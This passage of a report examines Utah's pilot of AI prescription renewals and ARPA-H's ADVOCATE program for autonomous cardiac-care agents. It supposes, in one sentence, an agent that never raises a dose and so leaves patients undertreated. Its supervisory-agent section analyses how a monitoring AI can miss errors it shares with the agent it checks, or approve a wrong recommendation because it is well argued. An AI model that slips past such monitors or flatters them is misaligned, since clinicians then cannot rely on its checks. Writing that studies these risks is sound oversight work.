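| Inflammation and pain | 50 | Ibuprofen, albuterol, prednisone |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | Lisinopril, amlodipine, atorvastatin |
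| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | Omeprazole, vitamin D, folic acid |
| Mental and brain health | 21 | Sertraline, donepezil, rizatriptan |
| Women's health | 15 | Birth control pills, estradiol |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin, levothyroxine |
| Eyes | 8 | Latanoprost, timolol |
| Men's health | 7 | Tamsulosin, sildenafil |
| Blood thinners | 5 | Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel |

Many entries, such as vitamin E and melatonin, are also available without a prescription. Others can cause serious harm if the patient's health has changed. Smith, the chair of the state medical board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that blood thinners can become dangerous when a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding. He often finds that a patient's situation has changed when he sees them again after six months. The AI's interview covers new illnesses and symptoms,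 but a patient may not notice a slow bleed for a while, and the AI cannot order a blood count.

Doctronic kept some of the riskiest drugs off the list, including lithium, insulin and warfarin, an older blood thinner that requires frequent blood tests. The ban on controlled substances rules out opioids and the stimulants used for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

Doctronic also left out injectable drugs, but the formulary does not show whether a drug is a tablet, a cream or an injection. At least one entry is unclear as a result, because medroxyprogesterone is listed as a contraceptive and doctors normally inject it for that purpose. The contract limits the AI to the listed drugs but does not expressly limit it to the listed conditions. The interview has to establish why each patient takes the drug, which matters for drugs like propranolol, which is listed for high blood pressure,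 migraine, anxiety and tremor.

Published counts of the drugs range from 190 to 192. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026) used the 192 entries in the signed contract. OAIP's undated slides for the medical board mention the removal of one drug, and Fierce Healthcare reported 191 in August. OAIP now lists butalbital and flecainide as removed, which leaves 190. News reports were already using 190 in January, but OAIP does not date the removals, so that figure may have been rounded.

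### The $4 fee

Doctronic charges patients $4 for each renewal, according to Medical Economics, and patients pay the pharmacy separately for the drug. The contract does not set the renewal fee, but it forbids the company from charging to create an account or to verify a patient's identity and prescription. A patient would pay about $16 a year in renewal fees per drug if each renewal covers 90 days, or about $48 if each covers 30 days.

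The $4 fee probably does not cover a careful review. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, it buys about a minute and a half. Doctronic therefore has a financial reason to want the later phases, in which physicians check cases afterwards and eventually check only a sample.

Medical Economics also reports that patients whom the AI does not clear can have a free video visit. The free visit is good for patients but makes escalation expensive for Doctronic, which otherwise charges $39 for one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less." The free visit seems to conflict with that aim, because Doctronic would save physicians' time if its AI escalated fewer cases. Regulators would need to look for missed escalations as well as unnecessary ones.

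### What Doctronic reports to the state

Doctronic must send OAIP a report every month. It has to include:

- how many renewal requests the AI accepted and how many it denied;
- how many decisions of each kind a physician reviewed, with a separate agreement rate for acceptances and denials;
- trends noticed by the company's physicians;
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without identifying details;
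- information about users and their complaints.

The separate agreement rates are useful because a single overall rate can hide missed refusals, but they don't show how serious each mistake was. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that OAIP has asked for that information too, and that physicians assess the risk in cases where they disagreed with the AI.

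Doctronic must also report harm from a renewal, but only if it learns of the harm. The contract does not require it to contact patients later or check hospital records. A patient who faints at home and goes to an emergency room might never tell the company, and the hospital would have no particular reason to tell it either.

Some of the planned reporting has started late. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) had received two monthly reports and had agreed with Doctronic to focus on safety first, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Data on costs, public health and effects on particular groups of patients would come later. OAIP also arranged for a third party to validate the figures, which the signed contract had not required.

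### The three phases

The signed contract reduces physician review in three stages:

| | When it applies | What physicians review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase 1** | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes out | AI approval rate, agreement rate, technical success |
| **Phase 2** | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus escalations requested by patients and pharmacists |
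| **Phase 3** | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | All of the above, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

In Phase 3, Doctronic must also analyze escalated cases every quarter and review the system's overall performance once a year.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) has since changed the count for Phase 1. According to its FAQ, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. This change accounts for most of the conflicting reports. The JAMA Health Forum article and a summary by Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, used the original count of 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, Fortune and Medical Economics all reported 250 per drug class or category in January. OAIP does not give the date of the change, so it is unclear whether the parties had agreed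 on it by the time of the January reports or Doctronic was describing what it planned to do.

OAIP describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, but the signed contract defines it by number of patients. A patient who takes three drugs could account for three prescriptions, so the pilot would reach 250 prescriptions sooner than 250 patients.

Under the new count, physicians must review many more prescriptions before the whole formulary can leave Phase 1. The minimum would be 2,250 if OAIP's medication groups are the nine classes on the drug list. Blood thinners could stay in Phase 1 while the more common blood pressure drugs moved ahead.

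But some of the classes are broad. The largest includes allergy tablets, asthma inhalers, prednisone, and hydroxychloroquine, a lupus and arthritis drug whose users need regular eye exams. If OAIP treats that class as one group, 250 reviews of allergy tablets and inhalers could meet the numerical requirement for all 49 remaining entries. Hydroxychloroquine might then enter Phase 2 before any physician has reviewed an AI decision about it.

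### The tests for moving to the next phase

After Doctronic reaches 250 prescriptions, OAIP must still approve the move to Phase 2. In its April letter, the Utah Department of Commerce says Doctronic must first show consistent safety. OAIP's FAQ describes a stricter test for clinical pilots in general, under which a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric rate of agreement with the physicians who check it, and a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance.

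Doctronic's signed contract names the rates that the company must measure but sets no minimum for any of them, and the two contract changes that OAIP lists do not add one. OAIP may have set a minimum elsewhere. Without a published minimum, outsiders cannot tell beforehand what result would be good enough, and OAIP could face pressure to accept whatever rate Doctronic achieves.

A sample of 250 can also miss rare mistakes. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 12 in every 1,000 renewals, at the 95% confidence limit. The 1,000 patients in Phase 2 would give a better estimate, but by then they would already have received their prescriptions.

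Reports also differ on Phase 2. Under the signed contract, physicians review every decision in Phase 2, and sampling begins in Phase 3. Fierce Healthcare wrote that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in Phase 2, and Fortune described a 10% review as the next step after the first 250 renewals. The April letter also distinguishes Phase 2 review from later sampling, and OAIP has not listed any change to this. The contract is the better authority, so Phase 2 should mean full review after the prescription goes out.

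Under the letter, review is to follow "soon after" the AI issues a prescription, but the contract sets no deadline. A patient may collect the drug the same day and could take seven doses of the wrong medicine before a review a week later. OAIP also has not explained whether the 1,000 patients in Phase 2 are now counted across all drugs or within each medication group.

Phase 3 relies on a much smaller check. Suppose the AI approves 1,000 renewals in a month and five are wrong. A random sample of 10% would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample about a 23% chance. Monthly sampling can reveal a widespread problem, but it will usually miss an occasional error. In this phase, patients rely mainly on the AI's own escalation rules and the pharmacist for protection.

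### Doctors still approve every renewal in Phase 1

Becker's Hospital Review reported, though not in its headline, that physicians were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class. Early coverage still often gave the impression that Utah patients were already getting drugs without a doctor's involvement. The state encouraged this impression by calling the system autonomous in its news release. Becker's also wrote that the AI sends an approved renewal directly to a pharmacy, which describes Phases 2 and 3 rather than Phase 1.

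Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare in August that there were still "doctors in the loop" but the AI was "doing all the work." The second claim is an exaggeration, because reviewing a case properly is also work.

According to that interview, the latest confirmation of the pilot's phase, the pilot was in Phase 1 about eight months after launch. Oskowitz had told Fortune in January that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year.

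### The end of the first year

The contract's original term ended in late October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, but had to do so at least 30 days before the term ended, by about September 24. OAIP then had to decide before the term expired. A May change to the state's sandbox law lets OAIP grant two extensions, so the pilot could in principle last until October 2028.

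As of October 24, OAIP's FAQ still listed the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026. According to the FAQ, the office had to decide whether to continue the pilot. The FAQ listed no extension, so it is unconfirmed whether Doctronic's relief continued after the first year. If it did not, the Division could again treat an AI renewal as unlicensed practice, and Doctronic would have had to send OAIP a final report by late November covering any patient harm, complaints and lawsuits.

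## ADVOCATE: the federal program to build an AI that treats heart disease

On January 13, 2026, a week after Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, the federal health research agency ARPA-H invited companies, universities and health systems to build an AI agent for heart patients. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as interviewing a patient and adjusting their medication. The program is called ADVOCATE, short for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation.

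Doctronic's AI operates under a state waiver and can only renew prescriptions at their current dose. ADVOCATE's agent would write new prescriptions and change existing ones, and ARPA-H wants the FDA to authorize it as a medical device.

### Why ARPA-H chose heart disease

More than 200,000 Americans die each year from preventable effects of cardiovascular disease, according to *ADVOCATE*, ARPA-H's web page for the program. The standard drugs are cheap and effective, but many patients do not get enough of them. Fewer than 25% of patients with heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, receive all the recommended care, according to Tempus (2026), one of the companies in the program. Hodson (2026) reports in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were taking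 target doses of at least three of the four main classes of drugs.

ARPA-H blames much of this on a shortage of specialists. Nearly half of US counties (1,454 of 3,143) have no practicing cardiologist, according to a 2024 analysis in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* that Hodson cites. These counties probably hold much less than half of the population, since specialists tend to work where more people live. The 1% figure also suggests that living near a cardiologist is not enough. Raising the doses takes repeated contact over many months, which even a nearby clinic may be too busy to manage. An agent could help with that work in both cities and rural counties.

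ARPA-H also had a regulatory reason for focusing on heart disease. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, used to work at the FDA. "The FDA cannot authorize an AI doctor," he said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, but it can authorize a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure. It is unclear how regulation applies to many low-risk products, and Warraich wanted a product that the FDA clearly had the power to regulate, so that ARPA-H and the FDA would have to work out what evidence generative AI needs. ARPA-H can legally reimburse the FDA for helping to speed up such projects.

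The program originally covered people recovering from heart attacks too. ARPA-H later removed them from the agent's requirements in an amendment. SamSearch's *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO)* (2026) dates that amendment to February 23. In January, ARPA-H estimated that success would save $55 billion a year in health care costs. In September, it estimated $28 billion for heart failure alone. It did not show its calculation either time. Saving $28 billion would mean saving about $3,600 a year for each of the roughly 7.7 million Americans with heart failure, which is a lot to expect from an untested product.

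### The patient-facing agent

ARPA-H's solicitation for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), sets the technical requirements. A primary care doctor or cardiologist would prescribe the agent to a patient, and the health system would control what the agent may do. The patient could reach it at any hour by app, website, phone call or text message.

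The agent would use data from the patient's electronic health record (EHR) and from devices such as blood pressure cuffs and scales. It would suggest diagnoses, change prescriptions, book appointments, and give advice on diet and exercise. Developers must build it on an existing AI model because ARPA-H will not pay for a new one.

ARPA-H wants the agent to do as much as possible by itself. Its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* tells applicants that "more automation is preferred." The February amendment made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in judging proposals, according to *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program* by Apadula, whose firm helps companies win federal awards.

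The solicitation sets these targets, among others:

| Measure | First phase (12 months) | Second phase (24 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy | Not inferior to cardiologists, on synthetic data | Not inferior to cardiologists, with simulated patients |
| Appropriate actions, such as prescriptions | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Appropriate triage | Over 85% | Over 95% |
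| Serious errors | Under 5% | Under 3% |
| Time to answer | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |
| EHR vendors supported | At least 1 | At least 2 |

"Not inferior" normally means that the agent may do slightly worse than the cardiologists, within a margin that researchers set beforehand. ARPA-H does not give the margin, define a serious error or say whether it counts errors per decision, conversation or patient. If it counts them per decision, an agent could make almost 30 serious errors in 1,000 decisions and still meet the final target. That would be far too many for an agent acting alone, so safety would depend heavily on the second AI.

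### The supervisory agent

A separate supervisory agent would monitor the first one after health systems start using it. It would examine what the patient tells the first agent and what that agent proposes, then estimate how urgent the case is, how accurate and certain the proposal is, and what could go wrong. It must also account for the risk of doing nothing, because an agent that never raised a dose would cause few obvious accidents but leave patients undertreated.

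The supervisor would then let the action go ahead or send it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning got worse over time, the supervisor would trigger a "hard stop" and put the agent into a "safe mode." ARPA-H does not specify which functions would still work in that mode. The supervisor must also keep a full log of the agent's activities and be able to send regulators data that do not identify patients.

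For this to work in real time, the two agents must exchange messages in under a tenth of a second, and the supervisor must be able to change the other agent's settings while that agent is running. By the end of the second phase, ARPA-H wants the supervisor to score above 95% on judging the other agent's accuracy and recognizing good treatment recommendations. The target for judging a case's urgency and risk is 97%.

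ARPA-H says it wants to move beyond having clinicians approve an AI's output before it affects a patient. The supervisor would replace most of that checking. It should also work for other diseases and with other companies' agents, and ARPA-H strongly prefers that its code be open source.

The FDA would review the supervisor differently from the patient-facing agent. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to qualify as a Medical Device Development Tool, an FDA status for tools that companies can use to develop and evaluate devices. That status is an awkward fit for software that would block or permit treatment in real time.

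### Trials within health systems

The third part of the program pays health systems to help build the agents and then test them. In the first months, the health systems give developers access to patient records and test versions of their EHR software. They also map how their clinics work, decide who is accountable for each risk, and set limits on what the agents may do without approval.

In the final 15 months, each health system would randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care. Researchers would compare hospital stays, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious side effects. They would also collect cost data that CMS and other insurers could use to decide whether to pay for such care. Heart failure suits a short trial because the patients are often very ill, so a real effect could show up fairly soon. Nearly half die within five years of diagnosis, according to Tempus.

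These trials should give much better evidence than Utah's pilot, which has no comparison group. ARPA-H barred any organization that applied to run the trials from joining a team that builds an agent, but individual clinicians can advise the developers if they disclose the conflict of interest.

### A heart-failure case: whether to raise a dose

Suppose a 66-year-old man with heart failure takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day. His doctor wants to raise the dose gradually, and the agent has to consider whether the patient is ready for 20 mg.

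A higher dose may help his heart, but it can lower his blood pressure too far, raise the potassium in his blood or strain his kidneys. Before proposing a change, the agent would need:

- **From the health record:** the type of heart failure, his other drugs, past reactions, and recent tests of his potassium and kidney function.
- **From devices at home:** his blood pressure, heart rate and weight over the past few weeks.
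- **From the patient:** whether he takes his tablets as prescribed, and whether he has been dizzy, swollen or short of breath.

ARPA-H does not set medical cutoffs for such decisions, so the numbers below are only illustrations:

| What the agent finds | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure 128/76, potassium 4.4, stable kidney function, no dizziness | The agent proposes 20 mg and the supervisor checks the proposal |
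| The same, but the last blood test was five months ago | The agent leaves the dose alone and arranges a new test |
| Potassium 5.6, or blood pressure 92/58 with dizziness | A clinician promptly decides whether to hold or lower the dose |
| Rapid weight gain and trouble breathing when lying down | The agent hands the case to the clinical team immediately |

In the first row, the agent would send the prescription if the supervisor and the health system's rules allowed it. It would then arrange another blood test, usually within a week or two, and record the change in the EHR.

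A clinician might still have to approve this routine increase. ARPA-H expects health systems to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations, but it does not list those situations. One hospital could require approval for every dose increase, while another might require it only when test results are abnormal. The same agent would then mostly give advice in the first hospital but act largely on its own in the second.

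Doctronic's AI does not see blood test results, so it could not make this decision safely even if Utah allowed it to change doses.

### The plan for FDA authorization

The solicitation describes a 39-month program:

- **Month 6:** Developers have first prototypes, which patients and clinicians can try for a few uses.
- **Month 9:** An independent evaluator starts testing the agents on synthetic patients.
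- **Month 12:** ARPA-H can drop teams that have made too little progress.
- **Month 18:** Teams have held formal meetings with the FDA.
- **Month 21:** The evaluator starts comparing the agents with cardiologists, using real people or simulated patients.
- **Month 24:** ARPA-H decides which agents enter the trials.
- **Months 25 to 39:** Health systems run the randomized trials.

Warraich told Fierce Healthcare in January that the 39 months would include FDA approval. ARPA-H had hoped to choose the teams in June but announced them in September, and it now describes ADVOCATE as a four-year program. If the 39 months began in September 2026, the trials would end around December 2029.

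Developers of the patient-facing agent must apply for authorization within 24 months of their awards, before the large trials start. Their first applications will therefore have to rely on the independent evaluations and smaller studies. Atman Health, one of the developers, plans a single-center study in which its system makes recommendations that do not affect care. According to Hodson, Atman will ask the FDA at month 12 for permission to test the system on patients, and will apply for authorization by month 24 through De Novo, the route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices.

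The FDA could authorize an agent on this evidence and use the trials to check it afterwards. If the agency waits for the trial results, authorization within 39 months looks unrealistic, because the trials are due to end in month 39.

Authorization would be the first for any generative AI. Generative AI is hard to test on a fixed set of cases, and this agent would be even harder to test because it would take several actions in a row and some mistakes with heart drugs could put a patient in the hospital within days.

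The agent may also change during the trials. ARPA-H wants developers to update it remotely in response to comments from patients and clinicians, so the last patients could use a different version than the first patients did. The FDA would have to decide which updates need a new review. In ARPA-H's September announcement, Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, called ADVOCATE critical to the agency's thinking about continuous monitoring of autonomous AI.

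### The September 2026 awards

ARPA-H selected six teams in September and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year, out of $62.7 million for the whole program:

| Team | Part | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Patient-facing agent | A language model talks with patients by voice, and a separate engine makes clinical decisions |
| Tempus AI | Patient-facing agent | An extension of its patient app, Olivia, with continuous monitoring and deeper analysis when a patient's health changes |
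| UpDoc | Patient-facing agent | A language model holds the conversation, and rules written by clinicians check every proposed action |
| Stanford University | Supervisory agent | A filter for unusual cases, then a screen based on rules, then an AI auditor that explains its verdict on each claim |
| Duke University | Health system trials | Tests in five health systems and at rural sites, using two major brands of EHR |
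| Kaiser Permanente | Health system trials | Deployment across 21 medical centers and more than 260 clinics |

Doctronic is not among them. It would have been an unlikely candidate because ARPA-H excluded patient-facing technology whose developers were not seeking FDA authorization, and Doctronic maintains that its AI practices medicine under state law.

ARPA-H's announcement does not break down the total by team, but some awards are public. Tempus will receive up to $9.5 million. Kaiser Permanente will receive up to $16 million over three years. UpDoc will receive up to $9.2 million (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). The company names Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA as partners (UpDoc, 2026).

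Neither Atman nor UpDoc lets the language model make the final clinical decision. Atman's engine contains more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses, and it records the logic behind each recommendation. Given the same information, it should always reach the same answer. This makes its decisions easier to inspect, but the engine still depends on the language model to interpret records and understand the patient. If the man in the example mentions that he "went a bit gray" on standing up and the model misses that he nearly fainted, the engine will apply its rules to the wrong facts.

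It would also make an FDA authorization less of a precedent than ARPA-H hopes. The FDA would be approving generative AI to talk to patients and read their records, while more traditional software set the dose.

Kaiser's trial may not test full autonomy either. It will enroll about 2,500 patients in Northern California. For half of them, the agent will help patients and their physicians with treatment decisions, and Kaiser promises "appropriate cardiologist oversight" when it brings the agents into its clinics. A good result would show that the agent is useful to doctors with access to specialists, but it would be much weaker evidence that the agent would work in a county with no cardiologist.

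Duke's project is closer to that problem because its five health systems serve large rural populations. The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) leads the project with the American Heart Association. Manesh Patel, the project's technical lead, says AI in medicine has "great promise but little proof."

### Doubts about one AI supervising another

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected in January that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight" raises serious safety concerns. He supported using AI to help physicians reach more patients but said that mistakes in heart care can kill. The American Heart Association backed the program but said it does not see AI as a replacement for cardiologists. The association has since joined Duke's team, which gives it a stake in ADVOCATE.

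ARPA-H partly agrees with Whyte. Its program page says there is no clear way yet to ensure that clinical agents work safely at scale, and Warraich thinks the supervisor is harder to build than the agent it will monitor.

The supervisor AI can make the same mistake as the agent it checks. If both learned from records in which doctors often ignored mildly high potassium, the supervisor might approve dose increases it should stop. It might also accept a wrong recommendation because the agent explains it well.

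As its main safeguard, ARPA-H requires different teams to develop and train the two agents separately, partly to avoid what it calls "AI sycophancy." Clinicians will check the supervisor's judgments and correct it, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will test both kinds of agent, including on unusual cases. Duke will also evaluate the supervisor.

The supervisor's independence from the agent strongly affects how many errors get through. As a rough example, if the agent makes 30 serious errors in 1,000 decisions and the supervisor catches 95% of them, one or two would get through. But if ten of those errors came from a blind spot that both systems shared, the supervisor would miss all ten and perhaps one of the others.

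False alarms would also burden clinicians. If the supervisor wrongly flagged 5% of the 970 sound decisions, they would receive about 49 false alarms along with 28 or 29 real ones. Doctors who find that most warnings are mistaken may start approving flagged cases without much thought.

The two agents are also not fully separate. Their developers must pool data and combine their work into one product, and both agents will learn from the same health systems' records. The January solicitation did not require the developers to use different underlying AI models. Separate teams can still build different safeguards, but those safeguards might not remove errors that come from shared data or similar models.

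ARPA-H also chose only one team, Stanford's, to build the supervisor. It can drop a weak patient-facing agent and still have two others, but it has no replacement if Stanford's system fails. If the schedule holds, the first independent test of that system will start around June 2027.

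## Whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe

ADVOCATE's developers plan to ask the FDA to authorize their agents as medical devices. Doctronic relies on a contract with Utah, which cannot waive federal law. Two parts of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act could prevent Doctronic's AI from prescribing. The device rules generally require a company to get FDA authorization before selling software that treats disease. The prescription rules let pharmacies dispense certain drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law." Neither FDA clearance nor a state license would satisfy both requirements.

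Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, raised both problems in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with Ravi Parikh and I. Glenn Cohen. She explains them in *Paper*, a university news release about the article.

### Is the renewal system a medical device?

Aguilar (2026), in *When is an AI doctor a medical device?*, reported that Doctronic considered itself exempt from FDA authority because its AI practices medicine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

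1. States decide who may practice medicine.
2. Deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug is the practice of medicine.
3. Utah has agreed to let Doctronic's AI make that decision.
4. The AI is therefore Utah's responsibility and not the FDA's.

The conclusion does not follow, although the first two premises are sound and the third is true within the limits of the contract. The same task can fall under both kinds of law. For example, a radiologist who reads a CT scan is practicing medicine, yet the FDA regulates software that reads CT scans. In addition, the federal provision that protects medical practice covers only the use of legally marketed devices, so it does not help a company whose device still needs authorization.

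Doctronic's better argument is that device law is a poor fit for this kind of product. Bressman agrees on this point and would prefer a licensing system for AI. After the FDA published its August discussion paper on generative AI, some legal experts questioned the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. These are good reasons for Congress to change the law, but the current definition of a device has no exception for products that do a doctor's work.

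The opposing argument starts from that definition:

1. Software is a device if its maker intends it for treating disease, unless an exclusion applies.
2. Doctronic intends its system to decide whether patients continue their treatment.
3. The exclusion for clinical decision support software does not cover the system.
4. The system is therefore a device.

Utah's description of the pilot casts some doubt on the second premise. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls routine renewals "administrative work" that slows clinics down. But *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a description of the system as one that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow." That description supports Doctronic's claim to be practicing medicine, but it makes the software sound much more like a device. Whether the third premise holds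 depends on the phase of the pilot.

### The decision-software exclusion in each phase

Doctronic's legal argument is strongest in Phase 1, when a physician decides whether to accept the AI's proposal before any prescription goes out. The system works from interview answers and prescription records, not from scans or sensor signals, and the physician can read the interview. As designed, this resembles software that advises a professional.

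One difficulty is that the exclusion is for software that makes recommendations to professionals, and this system also talks to patients. Doctronic could reply that an interview only collects information, which would be reasonable as long as the AI gives no medical advice before the physician decides.

A proposal to renew a prescription is also a single recommendation, which the January guidance allows only when no other option is clinically appropriate. Renewing lisinopril may be the only appropriate choice for one patient, but another patient's physician could order a blood test first or approve a shorter supply.

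The physician must also be able to check the reasons for the recommendation without relying mainly on the software. The consumer group Public Citizen and ten other organizations warn in *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems* that supervision can turn into "rubber-stamp approval." The $4 renewal fee adds to that risk. Hurried reviews would not automatically bring the software under device rules, because the criterion concerns what the software enables physicians to do, but they would weaken Doctronic's case.

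The most serious problem for Doctronic's defense in Phase 1 is that the phase is meant to prepare the AI to work without prior review. Device law depends on intended use, so the FDA could treat the system as a device from the first day. The defense is arguable, but a cautious company would not want to depend on it.

In Phase 3, the exclusion almost certainly does not apply, because the AI issues the prescription itself and no professional receives a recommendation beforehand. A pharmacist sees the renewal, but as an order to dispense a drug, not as advice on whether to prescribe it.

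The same is true of Phase 2, although physicians review every case afterwards. The University of Illinois release omits this phase and describes the AI as working without human oversight of individual decisions after the first 250 renewals. The later review hardly matters for the exclusion, because it cannot turn a decision already made into a recommendation.

Most published legal opinion favors treating the system as a medical device subject to FDA regulation. Gerke and her co-authors wrote that it "should probably be considered a device," in a passage quoted by Public Citizen. Bressman thinks it meets the definition of a device under the FDA's guidance documents. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on autonomous prescribing, reads the January guidance as placing autonomous agents under FDA regulation, which is a fair inference from the criteria.

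### What the FDA's treatment of similar software suggests

The FDA's August discussion paper gives some idea of how its staff think about autonomous prescribing. It places an AI that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat at a lower risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). On the same scale, renewing omeprazole for heartburn would presumably rank well below renewing the blood thinner apixaban.

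Since the paper is about medical devices, the example suggests that the FDA thinks prescribing software can be a device. But Covington notes that the paper leaves open which AI functions are devices, and that the FDA expects some AI agents to fall outside device regulation.

The FDA is also considering whether software that patients use without a clinician carries more risk because patients are less able to judge its answers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency links this idea to the exclusion's requirement for independent review. For example, a patient who tells the AI that she feels fine can't easily check whether it should have asked for a potassium test.

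Innolitics reports that the FDA has already cleared a related product from UpDoc, now one of the ADVOCATE developers. The software, which received 510(k) clearance on December 23, 2025, uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for decisions, under a clinician's supervision. Bressman's April statement that the FDA had not authorized any generative AI model therefore needs qualifying, and an ADVOCATE agent would not be the first authorized product to contain one. In July, an FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots. That statement and Innolitics's report could both be right if the FDA regards UpDoc's product as treatment software with a conversational interface.

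A supervised version of Doctronic's system might be able to follow the same route. UpDoc's clearance helps much less with Phase 3. *The Clinician's Veto* found no autonomous prescribing service that the FDA had cleared.

If Doctronic's system is a device, it would typically need authorization before reaching the market, even for a pilot, according to Gerke. The usual way to test an unauthorized device on patients is a study under the FDA's investigational device rules, and a contract with Utah does not replace such a study.

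### Who is the prescriber?

Section 503(b) of the same Act currently allows a pharmacy to dispense covered drugs only on a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to administer them, according to LegiList's summary, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*. The prescriber must also authorize any refill. Gerke reads the plain text as requiring a licensed human.

Dispensing a prescription drug without a valid prescription counts as "misbranding" under federal law, even if the label is accurate. Misbranding can carry civil or criminal penalties, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. Because the rule governs dispensing, a pharmacy that fills an invalid renewal could also face penalties. Utah's contract protects only Doctronic and its providers, and only from state enforcement.

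The case against the AI as prescriber has four steps:

1. Federal law requires the authorization of a practitioner licensed by law.
2. A practitioner is licensed only if a state has granted a license.
3. Utah has not licensed the AI. It has agreed not to punish unlicensed prescribing.
4. A renewal that only the AI has authorized therefore breaks the federal rule.

The contract supports the third step because it exempts the AI from holding a license in good standing. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Michelle Mello of Stanford likewise describes a state agreement not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws. An agreement not to enforce those laws does not give the AI a license.

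A defender of the pilot would probably dispute the second step. Congress left licensing to the states and did not write "human" into the rule, so a state's formal permission to prescribe might count as a license in substance. Utah's 2026 amendments support this argument a little by clarifying that an agreement can permit an AI product that state law would otherwise block. But a one-year contract that either OAIP or the company can end at any time does not look much like a professional license. Utah also promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, a promise it would not have needed if the AI had a license.

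Doctronic can also point to the physician named on every renewal. In Phase 1, naming the physician probably satisfies the federal prescription rule, because a physician licensed in Utah has looked at the case and approved it. It should make no difference that software prepared the paperwork. The pilot was still in Phase 1 in August, so it may not have violated that rule by then, even if the system was already an unauthorized device.

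The physician's name is much less useful in the later phases, when the physician may not have seen the case. Doctronic could compare its AI to a nurse who renews drugs under a written protocol, as in the Milwaukee clinic described earlier, where physicians did not look at every request either. The comparison is partly sound, but the nurse held a license and worked for a clinic that was treating the patient. Doctronic's named physician may never have had contact with the person taking the drug. Gerke thinks a refill is probably lawful only if a human clinician is involved in the decision, and a physician who is only named on a form is not involved.

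The plain reading of section 503(b) seems stronger than the defense of Phases 2 and 3. Bressman calls the legal picture unsettled "at minimum."

### The FDA's inaction

In April, Bressman wrote that Doctronic said it had not communicated with the FDA, but he added that this might change soon. By July, the company's executives would not say whether it had.

That month, the Associated Press reported that the FDA "has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene." The phrase comes from the summary of the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) on the website of the Utah radio station KUER. In the article itself, Perrone writes more generally that the agency has indicated a hands-off approach, "at least under the current administration." He quotes an FDA spokesperson who spoke of encouraging innovation while keeping safety central and did not mention Doctronic in the quotation.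 The article is good evidence of the FDA's attitude, but it does not report a formal decision about the pilot.

Even a firm plan not to intervene would be different from permission:

| FDA position | What the agency does | What the company gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Reviews evidence and allows sale for a stated use | The right to sell the device for that use | UpDoc's supervised software |
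| Enforcement discretion | States that it will not enforce certain requirements, usually on conditions | A stated policy to rely on, which the FDA can withdraw | Dexcom's program in TEMPO |
| Inaction | Takes no enforcement action and makes no commitment | No assurance | Doctronic |

Gerke says the pilot "might be a violation of the law," and the FDA has not acted on it. That inaction does not establish whether she is right or mean that anyone at the agency has found the system safe. The FDA has also not set conditions for the pilot like those Dexcom accepted in TEMPO.

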